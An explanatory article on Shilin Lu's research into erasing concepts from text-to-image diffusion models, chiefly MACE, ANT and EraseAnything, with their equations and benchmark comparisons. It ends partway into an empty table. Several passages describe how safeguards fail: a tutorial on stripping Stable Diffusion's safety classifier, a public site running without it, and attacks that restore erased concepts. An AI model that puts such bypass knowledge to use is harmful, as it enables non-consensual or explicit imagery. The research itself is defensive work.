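# Shilin Lu: research on concept erasure, image composition and watermarking

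## Shilin Lu's career and the technology behind the research

Shilin Lu (卢仕霖) is a doctoral researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Lu works on text-to-image models, AI systems that produce an image from a written prompt, and on protections against their misuse. Lu's best-known result is MACE (2024), a method that alters such a model so that it no longer generates chosen people, objects or styles. Lu's other papers describe methods for inserting an object from one picture into another and for hiding watermarks that a matching decoder can later read to show where an image came from.

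The work matters for AI safety mainly because of how developers release these models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a prompt or block a finished picture. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training, anyone can run the model at home and switch off those checks. A user can then ask for sexual images of a real person or a fake news photograph. Researchers in concept erasure, the field MACE belongs to, try to build the protection into the weights themselves. Watermarking is for people who want to prove where an image came from after someone else has edited it.

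Lu lists generative models and AI security as research interests on the home page, and describes a commitment to addressing the "security, privacy, and copyright challenges" that these models pose. Neither the home page nor the CV contains a statement on extinction risk or AI policy.

### Education and publications

Lu studied communication engineering at Shandong University in China from 2017 to 2021 and took a master's degree in the same subject at NTU in 2021–22. According to Lu's CV, Lu began a doctorate in artificial intelligence there in June 2022. Adams Wai-Kin Kong of NTU and Yanzhu Liu supervise it.

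Lu's first paper, from the undergraduate years, was about detecting copy-move forgeries. In these, someone copies part of a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph, for instance to cover an object. The method looks for pairs of matching points, discards the accidental matches, and examines growing circles around the remaining pairs to map the copied area. During the doctorate, Lu began working on the models that make such fakes easy to produce.

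Several of Lu's co-authors were also Lu's students. According to the CV, Lu supervised the master's dissertations of Leyang Li in 2023–24 and, from August 2024, of Zihan Zhou, Shaocong Zhang and Zhuming Lian. Three of these students later shared first authorship of a paper with Lu. Li's paper was on the erasure method ANT. Lian's, *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (Lu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), presents SHINE, a method for inserting objects into scenes. Zhou's, *DragFlow* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes a tool for editing pictures by dragging parts of them.

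The table gives the main papers in order, for the years to mid-2025 as Lu, in *Publications*, lists them.

| Year | Paper | Subject | Venue | Lu's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Copy-Move Image Forgery Detection | finding copied regions | *Multimedia Tools and Applications* | first of six |
| 2023 | TF-ICON | inserting objects | ICCV | first of three |
| 2024 | MACE | concept erasure | CVPR | first of five |
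| 2025 | VINE (*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*) | watermarking | ICLR | first of five |
| 2025 | EraseAnything | concept erasure in newer models | ICML | second of eleven |
| 2025 | ANT (*Set You Straight*) | concept erasure | ACM Multimedia | joint first of four |
| 2025 | SHINE | inserting objects | ICLR 2026 | joint first of six |
| 2025 | DragFlow | editing by dragging | ICLR 2026 | joint first of seven |

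Lu also co-wrote *Revoking Amnesia*, a 2025 preprint by Daiheng Gao and colleagues that describes an attack on this kind of protection by bringing erased concepts back. Lu is fourth of its eight authors.

Singapore's National Research Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority funded at least one of Lu's papers, SHINE, through their Trust Tech Funding Initiative. SHINE is a tool for making convincing photomontages, which may seem an odd fit for a programme with that name. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's ethics statement that people could use it to harass others or spread misinformation.

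Lu's home page has no news later than July 2025, when it still described Lu as a third-year student, so the most recent evidence comes from papers. Two from early 2026 list NTU as Lu's affiliation. *LUVE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates very high-resolution video. *MFSR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sharpens low-resolution photographs in a single step, a subject Lu had worked on with several of the same people in 2024. A third paper, *Visual Document Understanding and Reasoning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from CVPR 2026, uses several cooperating AI agents to read documents. Lu is the fifth author on all three, and none of them deals with erasure or watermarks, so they are weak evidence of where Lu's own research is heading.

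### From noise to a picture

Take the prompt "a photo of an airplane". A diffusion model makes a picture for it by starting from random noise and removing that noise in many small steps. It acquires this ability in training. Developers take a real photograph with its caption, mix random noise into the photograph, and train a network to predict the noise they added. In symbols, the mixture at timestep $t$ is

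$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. At a high timestep hardly anything but noise is left, while at a low one the photograph is nearly intact. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture, the timestep and the caption $c$ as input, and training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$.

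To generate an image, the software runs this process in reverse. It starts with pure noise at the highest timestep, has the network predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this at a lower timestep. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the open-weight model from 2022 on which Lu and colleagues built MACE, has a thousand timesteps in training but uses only some of them to generate an image. Wang and colleagues report that sharpening photographs, a related task, usually takes 20 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion also reduces computation by denoising a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end.

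Zhao and colleagues examined the half-finished output of a video model at several timesteps and found that broad structure emerged first, in the noisy stage, and fine texture only afterwards. Earlier studies had reported the same pattern. In the airplane example, the first steps form a long shape across a pale background, and the last ones add windows and rivets. Interfering with the first steps can therefore spoil the whole composition, so ANT acts only from the middle of the process onwards.

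Most systems also amplify the influence of the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and the number $w$ sets its strength. It requires a second run of the network at every step. Reversing the direction of the difference pushes the picture away from airplanes, and some erasure methods, including ANT, use this as a training signal.

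### How words reach the picture

Before any denoising starts, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 these vectors act on the picture through cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes a query vector $q_i$ for every region $i$ of the image. For every word $j$ it computes a key $k_j = W_k e_j$ and a value $v_j = W_v e_j$, where $e_j$ is the word's vector and $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The layer then works out how much weight region $i$ gives to word $j$, and adds up the values accordingly:

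$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose a region where the fuselage is forming gives a weight of 0.8 to "airplane" and spreads the other 0.2 over the rest of the prompt. The region then receives mostly the value vector of "airplane". A region in the corner may give the word almost no weight and end up as sky. Roughly speaking, a word's key determines which regions it affects, and its value determines what it adds to them.

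A word's attention weights across all regions of the image form a map of where that word affects the image. In SHINE, Lu and colleagues turn the maps for the words that name the inserted object into a mask, which follows a long or irregular object more closely than the rectangle a user draws.

In this model, words affect the picture only through $W_k$ and $W_v$, which make up a small part of its weights. These matrices are therefore an obvious place to start when trying to stop "airplane" from producing airplanes. But the text encoder mixes information between words, so the vectors of the words after "airplane" also carry traces of it. An edit that deals only with the word itself leaves those traces in place.

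Newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are rectified flow transformers, which learn to move along a straight line between noise and image and process words and image regions in one joint attention operation instead of using a separate cross-attention layer. Methods built for older models may not work as well on them. When Zhou and colleagues applied existing drag-editing techniques to Flux, they gained little over Stable Diffusion. They attribute this to the networks' internal representations, in which each point summarises a wide area of the picture in the older network but covers a narrow patch in the newer one, and so carries less meaning. SHINE tested the effect of blurring each input to attention in Flux separately. Blurring the text keys or text values hardly changed the picture, whereas blurring the image queries damaged its quality but kept its layout. Blurring is a much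 cruder operation than erasing, so this does not prove that edits to the text side fail in Flux, but it suggests that a method tuned to the keys and values of Stable Diffusion v1.4 needs fresh testing there. EraseAnything is motivated by the same concern.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further in order to change its behaviour. Doing this to every weight is expensive, and it can damage abilities that nobody meant to touch. A LoRA module (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way. It leaves a large weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

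$$W' = W + BA.$$

In the widest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4, $W_k$ has 1,280 rows and 768 columns, or 983,040 numbers. If $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, they have 8,192 numbers in total, less than one per cent as many, and training adjusts only those. Afterwards the user can keep the module as a separate file or add it permanently to $W$.

LoRA corrections can serve different purposes. SHINE can use a LoRA module to teach a model what a particular object looks like. LUVE trains two modules, one for the noisy timesteps and one for the late ones. MACE trains a separate module to remove each unwanted concept, and then has to combine up to a hundred of them without letting them interfere with each other.

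### What concept erasure is, and the alternatives

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer generates a chosen person, object, style or kind of content, even when prompted to. The model still has to generate something for "a photo of an airplane", so many methods choose a substitute in advance, called the anchor concept. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) lists its anchors for ten kinds of object. It replaces airplane with sky, which is sensible because the sky would remain without the airplane, but it also replaces dog with cat and ship with airplane. Such choices are largely a matter of taste, which Lu and colleagues count as a weakness of anchor-based methods in their paper on ANT.

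Researchers judge the result on three properties. Efficacy is how well the model keeps airplanes out of the picture when the prompt names them. Generality is how well the erasure covers other wordings, such as "aircraft" or "a jet on a runway". Specificity is how well the model still draws everything else, including near neighbours such as birds and helicopters. Generality and specificity conflict, because an edit broad enough to cover every synonym can easily affect the neighbours as well. The 2026 method's formula has one term that suppresses the target and another that preserves both general and neighbouring concepts, with adjustable weights to balance them.

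One alternative to concept erasure is to filter outputs with a separate classifier that blocks any finished picture showing an airplane. This leaves the model's abilities intact and is easy to update, and it may well be the better tool for a company that serves pictures from its own computers. With open weights it offers little protection, since whoever runs the model can delete the filter. Another alternative is to remove every airplane from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This keeps the model from learning the concept in the first place, but it requires a full training run each time the list of unwanted concepts changes, and it depends on finding all the offending images among hundreds of millions or more. Concept erasure takes far less compute than retraining and is harder to remove than a filter, but it starts from a model that has already learned what an airplane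 looks like. Researchers are still studying whether the edit removes that knowledge or only blocks the usual way to reach it, and *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) proposes probes for auditing models after erasure.

Two automatic measures recur in tests of all these methods. The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text. After "airplane" has been successfully erased, images should score low against that word, while images generated from unrelated prompts should match those prompts as well as before. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures image quality by comparing the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

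## MACE: how it removes up to 100 concepts, and the authors' tests

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed MACE (mass concept erasure) to remove up to 100 concepts from a text-to-image model at once while preserving its other abilities. The user supplies a trained model and a list of phrases, such as "airplane" or "Bill Clinton", and gets back a model with altered weights. The user doesn't have to provide synonyms or the model's training data.

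### Why change the model itself

Stable Diffusion comes with a classifier that withholds explicit images, and Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 tutorial on removing it "in 5 seconds". At least one public service seems to have run without the classifier. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues gave the website lexica.art examples that they knew would trigger the classifier, and the site produced the images anyway.

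Retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaned data would take more than 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, and it may not work well. According to Lu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produces explicit images despite its filtered training data, and it draws ordinary subjects worse than earlier versions. Artists can "cloak" their pictures with tiny changes that make them hard for a model to learn from, but this protects only pictures they have not yet posted.

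*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) had already made the same case, arguing that removing a concept from a model's weights makes them safe to distribute. It introduced ESD, a method that fine-tunes a model to steer away from a concept. The safety of the weights depends on how hard it is to bring the concept back, and none of the four tests in the MACE paper involves an attacker trying to do that.

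Lu and colleagues judge an edit by its efficacy, generality and specificity. For efficacy, they also require the picture to look natural, so an erased celebrity should turn into another person rather than a smear.

### Stage one: cleaning the neighbouring words

Lu and colleagues showed that a target concept leaves strong traces in the other words of a prompt. They took a prompt about a puppy and replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt. The model still drew a puppy. The same happened with prompts about a cat on a beach and a ship on a lake.

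MACE therefore edits the key and value matrices so that neighbouring words behave as if the prompt had never mentioned the target. Compare "an airplane at dawn" with "a sky at dawn". The edit moves the key of "dawn" in the airplane prompt towards the key that "dawn" has in the sky prompt. It leaves the key of "airplane" alone for now, to protect other concepts that involve the word. In symbols, MACE looks for a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

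$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|W' e_i^f - W e_i^g\right\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m}\left\|W' e_i^p - W e_i^p\right\|^2 .$$

Here $W$ is the original key matrix, $e_i^f$ is the vector of a neighbouring word in a prompt that contains the target, and $e_i^g$ is the vector of the same word after the substitution. The vectors $e_i^p$ belong to words whose behaviour should stay the same. By default they come from the captions of MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The factor $\lambda_1$ weights the preservation term. MACE changes the value matrix in the same way.

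This problem needs no training. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_i W e_i^g (e_i^f)^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_i W e_i^p (e_i^p)^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i e_i^f (e_i^f)^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_i e_i^p (e_i^p)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

A one-number version makes the trade-off visible. Let the old weight be 2, the neighbouring word 1, its replacement 0.5 and the preserved word 1. To erase the trace completely, the new weight $w'$ would have to be 1, since the target output is $2 \times 0.5$. To preserve the other word completely, it would have to stay at 2. The objective is $(w'-1)^2 + \lambda_1 (w'-2)^2$, and its minimum lies at

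$$w' = \frac{1 + 2\lambda_1}{1 + \lambda_1}.$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1$ the new weight is 1.5, halfway between the two demands. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ it is about 1.09, close to full erasure. The conflict is at its worst in this example because both words have the same value. Real word vectors have 768 entries, so the matrix can much more easily change one word and leave another unchanged.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues had already used almost the same formula in UCE, the method from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. They apply it to the target phrase itself, so that an artist's name gets the keys and values of the word "art". An edit takes less than a minute. MACE's first stage is new mainly in its choice of words to edit.

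### Stage two: one module per concept

After stage one the word "airplane" can still produce an airplane. MACE deals with this by training a separate LoRA module for each target. Stable Diffusion v1.4 first generates eight pictures of the target, and Grounded-SAM, a program that outlines named objects, marks the region where the target appears. The software then adds noise to a picture up to some timestep $t$, runs the model from stage one on it, and measures how much attention each region pays to the target's words. Training reduces the quantity

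$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l}\left\|A_{t,l}^{i} \odot M\right\|_F^2 ,$$

where $S$ contains the words of the target phrase, $A_{t,l}^{i}$ is the attention map of word $i$ in layer $l$, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. The double bars with the $F$ mean that one squares all the entries and adds them up. A spot on the fuselage that gives "airplane" a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.64 to the loss, and at a weight of 0.1 it contributes only 0.01.

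Each LoRA module is the smallest possible, with one column and one row. In the widest layers, this gives 2,048 trainable numbers per matrix. Training takes 50 steps per module, or 120 for explicit content.

The choice of timestep matters most for people who share a name. In the noisy early stage, a portrait of Bill Clinton and one of Bill Murray both begin as a vague face that could be anyone's. The identity becomes clear only after a turning point. Training on the early stage would therefore damage every Bill. Lu and colleagues draw the timesteps for training from the distribution

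$$\xi(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sigma\big(0.05\,(t-200)\big) - \sigma\big(0.05\,(t-400)\big)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a plateau between 200 and 400 with steep sides. Timesteps 100 and 500 are already less than one per cent as likely as 300. Lu and colleagues note that this brings little when the list is short or the names on it do not overlap.

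### Stage three: merging the modules

MACE has to combine a hundred separately trained modules into one model. Training a single model on one concept after another tends to undo the earlier erasures, and training it on all of them together makes the concepts interfere with one another. Taking a weighted average of the finished modules also causes interference.

MACE instead records what each module does to the words of its own concept and looks for one matrix that reproduces all of this. Lu and colleagues minimise

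$$\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|W^{*} e_{ij}^f - (W' + \Delta W_i)\, e_{ij}^f\right\|^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{j=p+1}^{p+m}\left\|W^{*} e_j^p - W e_j^p\right\|^2 ,$$

where $q$ is the number of concepts, $\Delta W_i$ is the module for concept $i$, and $e_{ij}^f$ are the word vectors for that concept. The merged matrix $W^{*}$ should treat Clinton's name as Clinton's module does, and preserved words as the original model did. This has a direct solution of the same kind as in stage one. The finished model is no larger than the original and has no separate add-on that a user could unplug.

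### Objects and explicit content

Lu and colleagues ran all their main tests, published in 2024, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model. They compared MACE with UCE, two versions of ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Concept Ablation, and the method of Schramowski and colleagues, which steers pictures away from unsafe content during generation without changing the weights. ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u fine-tunes everything else. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark with more varied concepts, also includes MACE.

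The object test used ten models for each method, each with one class of the CIFAR-10 image collection erased, such as airplane, cat or truck. Each model generated 200 pictures of the erased object, 600 from three synonyms and 1,800 of the other nine objects, and CLIP classified them. On average, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 8.49% of MACE's pictures of it and 10.53% of those from synonyms, and it recognised the other objects in 97.35% of their pictures. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates, so one poor result lowers it sharply. MACE averages 92.61, and UCE, the next-best method, averages 85.48.

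Most of that lead comes from airplane and truck, on which UCE scores only 64.09 and 70.13. Over the other eight objects, MACE averages about 92.5 and UCE about 90.1, and UCE is slightly ahead on cat, with 97.70 to 97.56. The settings may also have helped MACE. Lu and colleagues used a preservation factor of 1,000 for airplane, cat and ship but 0.1 for truck, while they ran the rival methods with those methods' recommended configurations. Someone who wants to erase a new object would first have to find a suitable factor. Even before erasure, the model's pictures for the synonyms "equine", "steed" and "mount" counted as horses only 45.74% of the time, so part of the apparent generality for horses does not come from erasure.

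In the explicit-content test, the authors erased the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", then generated images from 4,703 risky prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from real users. The prompts cover violence and other disturbing material as well as nudity, and some look harmless but still yield inappropriate pictures, so they are a better test than prompts that simply name the erased words. NudeNet, an automatic detector of exposed body parts, made 743 detections for the unmodified model, 123 for ESD-u and 111 for MACE. It made 586 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version trained on filtered data, which supports the authors' doubts about retraining.

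MACE greatly reduces detections, from 743 to 111, but its lead over ESD-u is small. Of MACE's 111 detections, 75 are feet, bellies and armpits. Buttocks, female breasts and genitals alone account for 320 detections with the unmodified model, 34 with ESD-u and 27 with MACE. Detections of male genitals stayed at seven with MACE. The results have no error margins.

MACE's images also followed ordinary prompts a little less closely than the unmodified model's. Its CLIP score was 29.41, the lowest in the comparison, while the unmodified model scored 31.34. The images remained realistic, with the best FID at 13.42, compared with 14.04 for the unmodified model. Lu and colleagues found no consistent trend in either measure after fine-tuning and considered both to be within an acceptable range.

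### A hundred celebrities

The celebrity test best fits MACE's purpose. Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates recognisably, 100 to erase and 100 to keep. They ran the test with 1, 5, 10 and 100 people erased. For the largest run, they had each model generate 25 images of every person, from prompts such as "a sketch of" or "an oil painting of", and used an automatic celebrity detector to try to identify each face.

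After MACE had erased all 100, the detector recognised 4.31% of the pictures of erased celebrities and 84.56% of those of kept ones. Erasure therefore succeeded in $100 - 4.31 = 95.69\%$ of cases, and the overall score is

$$H_c = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{0.9569} + \dfrac{1}{0.8456}} \approx 0.8978,$$

or 89.78 out of 100. For the unmodified model the detector recognised 93.88% of the pictures of kept celebrities, so the edit cost them about nine percentage points.

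Competing methods did much worse at this scale. *Set You Straight* (2025), a later paper on ANT from Lu's group, gives numbers for results that the MACE paper shows only as graphs. UCE removed the targets almost perfectly, but the detector recognised only 37.90% of the pictures of celebrities it was meant to keep, for an overall score of 54.95. With ESD-u, fewer than half of the pictures contained a clearly recognisable face, compared with 98% for MACE. Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation barely erased anyone, but neither was designed for long lists.

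The specificity result may overstate how specific MACE is in practice, because the preservation term included the same 100 people on whom Lu and colleagues measured specificity. A user could protect a list of names in the same way, but the test did not cover celebrities who were neither erased nor protected.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of MACE and repeated the 100-celebrity run, with these results:

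| Version | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Kept celebrities recognised (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
| With modules, merged by weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| With modules, merged by stage three | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
| The same, with training focused on timesteps 200 to 400 | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

Cleaning the neighbouring words leaves most celebrities recognisable. Adding the modules by simple averaging removes them, but also removes two thirds of the celebrities meant to be kept. Replacing averaging with MACE's merging step raises the overall score by more than 21 points, and focusing on later timesteps raises it by almost 20 more. That last gain strongly supports the idea about shared names, since the lists of erased and kept celebrities contain several Bills, Johns and Pauls.

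Every version in the table includes stage one, however, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the full method would be without it. Stage one's cleaning of neighbouring words ought to help most with synonyms, which the celebrity test doesn't include. A further experiment varied which matrices the modules change. Changing only the keys gave 83.77 and changing only the values gave 83.73 at best, so changing both works better.

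### Artistic styles and the dispute over scale

For the style test, Lu and colleagues again erased 100 names and kept 100, this time of artists whose work Stable Diffusion v1.4 can imitate. They subtracted the CLIP score for erased styles from the score for kept ones, so a higher result is better. MACE scored 5.99 and UCE 4.39. UCE suppressed the erased styles more strongly but also damaged the kept ones.

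Lu and colleagues write that existing methods are typically restricted to "fewer than five concepts simultaneously". This is unfair to UCE, which Gandikota and colleagues had tested by erasing between 1 and 1,000 artists on a list of 1,000 and preserving the rest. With 100 artists erased, its FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, and its CLIP score had fallen only from 31.32 to 30.08. UCE broke down at 500 erased artists, where its FID reached 72.40.

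In Lu's tests, UCE broke down much sooner. After removing 100 styles, it had an FID of 77.72, against 12.71 for MACE. *Set You Straight* reports an FID of 106.57 for UCE after removing 100 celebrities. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes the same collapse, but it takes its baseline figures from the MACE paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

Both sets of results can be right. Lu and colleagues note that UCE had only 100 celebrities to preserve in their test, and it had equally few artists to preserve. UCE's formula protects only the concepts on its list, while MACE's also protects general knowledge drawn from everyday captions. Gandikota and colleagues also found that quality collapsed once the preserved names no longer outnumbered the erased ones. UCE might have done far better with a longer list, but the MACE paper doesn't include that comparison. MACE's advantage at 100 concepts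 is therefore clearest for users who cannot name hundreds of things to protect.

MACE's overall score falls noticeably as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 100. Lu and colleagues warn that this could become an obstacle to erasing thousands of concepts from more advanced models.

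## Concept erasure after MACE: newer methods and outside tests

MACE users have to choose a substitute for each concept they want to erase, and the choice affects the pictures. *Set You Straight*, the 2025 paper on ANT, shows that replacing "cat" with "forest" still gives acceptable pictures for simple prompts but incoherent ones for more complicated scenes. ESD needs no substitute because it steers away from the concept at every timestep, but its pictures often have visible faults. Leyang Li, Lu and two co-authors designed ANT to avoid both problems. Lu also helped bring concept erasure to Flux with EraseAnything, and other groups have since tested MACE.

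### ANT: changing direction partway

ANT grew out of an experiment with classifier-free guidance, the technique that exaggerates the influence of the prompt. Li, Lu and their co-authors let the prompt guide an unmodified model as usual at first, and then flipped the sign of the guidance at a chosen timestep $t'$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(t-t')\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

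Here $s$ is the guidance strength, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ is $+1$ before the switch and $-1$ after it. When the switch was well timed, a doctor became a fashion model and a man became a woman, and both images still looked like natural pictures of people. The process ran from timestep 50 down to 1. Switching at 45 ruined the image's structure, while switching at 25 changed only small details.

Anyone running an open-weight model could remove such a switch, so ANT trains the behaviour into the weights. Each training update uses one timestep from before the switch and one from after it. The model is trained to match the original model's prediction when guided towards "cat" at the first timestep and away from "cat" at the second. Two further loss terms keep the predictions for an empty prompt unchanged in both stages, because the guidance for every other prompt also starts from those predictions.

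The extra terms are essential. On MACE's test with 100 celebrities, *Set You Straight* reports an overall score of 86.80 when the erasing term is used alone at all timesteps, and 88.21 when it is restricted to the later ones. The gain is small because the model uses the same weights at every timestep, so training on the later timesteps also disturbs the earlier ones. With all the preservation terms, the score rises to 91.73.

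The paper describes the erasing stage as "mid-to-late", but its settings put the switch at 40 for celebrities, 43 for nudity and 47 for artistic styles. If these numbers are on the same scale as the demonstration, erasing starts early, after only three to ten of the 50 steps.

ANT uses MACE's framework to erase many concepts but skips the first stage. It trains each LoRA module with the new objective and merges the modules with MACE's formula, so it does not need Grounded-SAM to outline objects. The celebrity detector recognised the person in 4.30% of pictures of erased celebrities, the same as for MACE, and in 88.07% of pictures of kept celebrities, compared with 84.56% for MACE. This suggests that a different training objective can make MACE's first stage unnecessary, at least for celebrities, whose names have few synonyms.

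ANT's advantage over MACE is weaker when erasing 100 artistic styles. It scores higher (6.18 against 5.99), but only because it suppresses the erased styles more strongly. Its pictures in the kept styles match their prompts less well than MACE's (26.78 against 28.58), and so do its ordinary pictures (27.63 against 29.51).

ANT's most striking result is on nudity, where NudeNet made 23 detections across the 4,703 risky prompts, against 111 for MACE. Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of which weights to train. For this task, GPT-4 writes varied prompts about the concept, and the software finds which weights the training objective would change most for each prompt and random seed. ANT then trains only the weights selected for every prompt and seed. When Li, Lu and their co-authors trained the whole denoising network instead, NudeNet made 295 detections, and when they selected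 weights using a single prompt and seed, it made 323, both far worse than MACE.

The ANT paper tests the method only on the older type of network used in Stable Diffusion and leaves its resistance to hostile prompts for later work. Such resistance matters for all concept erasure methods because attackers can often recover erased concepts.

### EraseAnything: erasing concepts from Flux

*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first erasure method developed specifically for rectified flow transformers. Daiheng Gao led the work, and Lu is second of nine authors in the published version.

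Flux lacks the cross-attention layers that MACE edits, and it relies mainly on a different text encoder, T5, which represents whole sentences well but single words badly. When Gao and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", they found "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that chooses which concepts to protect by word similarity would therefore choose the wrong ones.

EraseAnything first tests a simple way to erase concepts from Flux. The model's joint attention has a column of weights for each word in the prompt, and setting the column for "soccer" to zero removes the ball from the picture. But the ball returns if a user types "soccerrs" instead. EraseAnything therefore trains a LoRA module for each concept, alternating between erasing that concept and preserving unrelated ones.

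The first task is erasure. One term steers the model away from the concept, much as ESD does, and another reduces the image's attention to the target word. The method shuffles the prompt's words each round so that the module doesn't just learn to ignore a certain position.

The second task is preservation. One term has the model reproduce a handful of pictures made from a fixed prompt. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains, this maintains the quality of the output. The other term compares attention patterns. GPT-4o supplies at least three unrelated concepts, and a dictionary tool supplies a synonym of the target. Training should make the pattern for "nude" resemble those of the unrelated words and differ from that of the synonym, which amounts to reducing

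$$\log\frac{\exp(F^{un}\cdot F^{syn}/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(F^{un}\cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)},$$

where $F^{un}$, $F^{syn}$ and $F^{k_i}$ are the patterns for the target, the synonym and the unrelated concepts, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The preprint prints this fraction upside down, which would reward the opposite of what its text describes.

Gao and colleagues call this a two-level optimisation, where the goal is to find, among the modules that erase the target, the one that best preserves everything else. In practice, the algorithm simply alternates between erasure and preservation steps, with a learning rate twice as high for erasure.

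They ran the same 4,703 prompts on Flux, with these results:

| Version of Flux | Nudity detections | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |

UCE removes the most nudity but badly damages ordinary pictures. EraseAnything offers the best balance, though it still leaves a third of the detections. MACE cuts detections by 58% on Flux, compared with 85% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which supports the claim that older methods lose much of their effectiveness on Flux. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods. Gao and colleagues found Flux's value matrices too sensitive to edit, so they made these methods change queries and keys, whereas MACE was designed to change keys and values.

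EraseAnything also trains only the queries and keys for the text. A trained edit to them can evidently do much more than the blurring in the SHINE experiments.

The other tests of EraseAnything are smaller. In a test on ten objects, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 12.5% of pictures and its synonyms in 18.6%, compared with 14.8% and 27.3% for Concept Ablation, the only other method in that test. Twenty volunteers also rated EraseAnything best overall. It is no replacement for MACE when erasing long lists of concepts. Gao and colleagues combine its modules by a normalised sum, and they report that each erasure weakens once there are ten or more.

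Later researchers use EraseAnything as a baseline for their own methods. *Z-Erase* (2026), which introduces a method for another kind of transformer, reports that EraseAnything sometimes fails to erase the concept or noticeably changes the meaning of the picture. *GEM* (2026) names a different method, EraseFlow, as the state of the art for Flux. Although both papers promote rival methods, EraseAnything no longer leads the field.

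*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as an extension of EraseAnything and shares two of its authors, Gao and Zhaoxin Fan, but Lu had no part in it. It looks for the update that erases the most while keeping the harm to other concepts below a set tolerance, whereas the original alternates between erasure and preservation. If the two goals conflict too strongly, the method removes part of the conflicting component from the update. For video, it erases the concept in reference frames first, then carries the change through the rest. Z-Erase uses a similar tolerance and criticises MACE for giving erasure and preservation fixed weights.

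### MACE in other groups' hands

The broadest outside test of MACE is *EMMA*, from the University of Osaka. It covers 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Its main innovation is to use prompts that describe a concept without naming it, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for "dog". ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and four native English speakers checked a sample. They picked the right concept from five options for 93% of the long descriptions.

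The erasure score is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier does not detect the erased concept. The retention score is the percentage in which it detects a concept that should have been kept. Each cell of the table gives the unmodified model's score, then MACE's.

| Domain | Erasure, concept named | Erasure, long description | Retention, random concepts | Retention, similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
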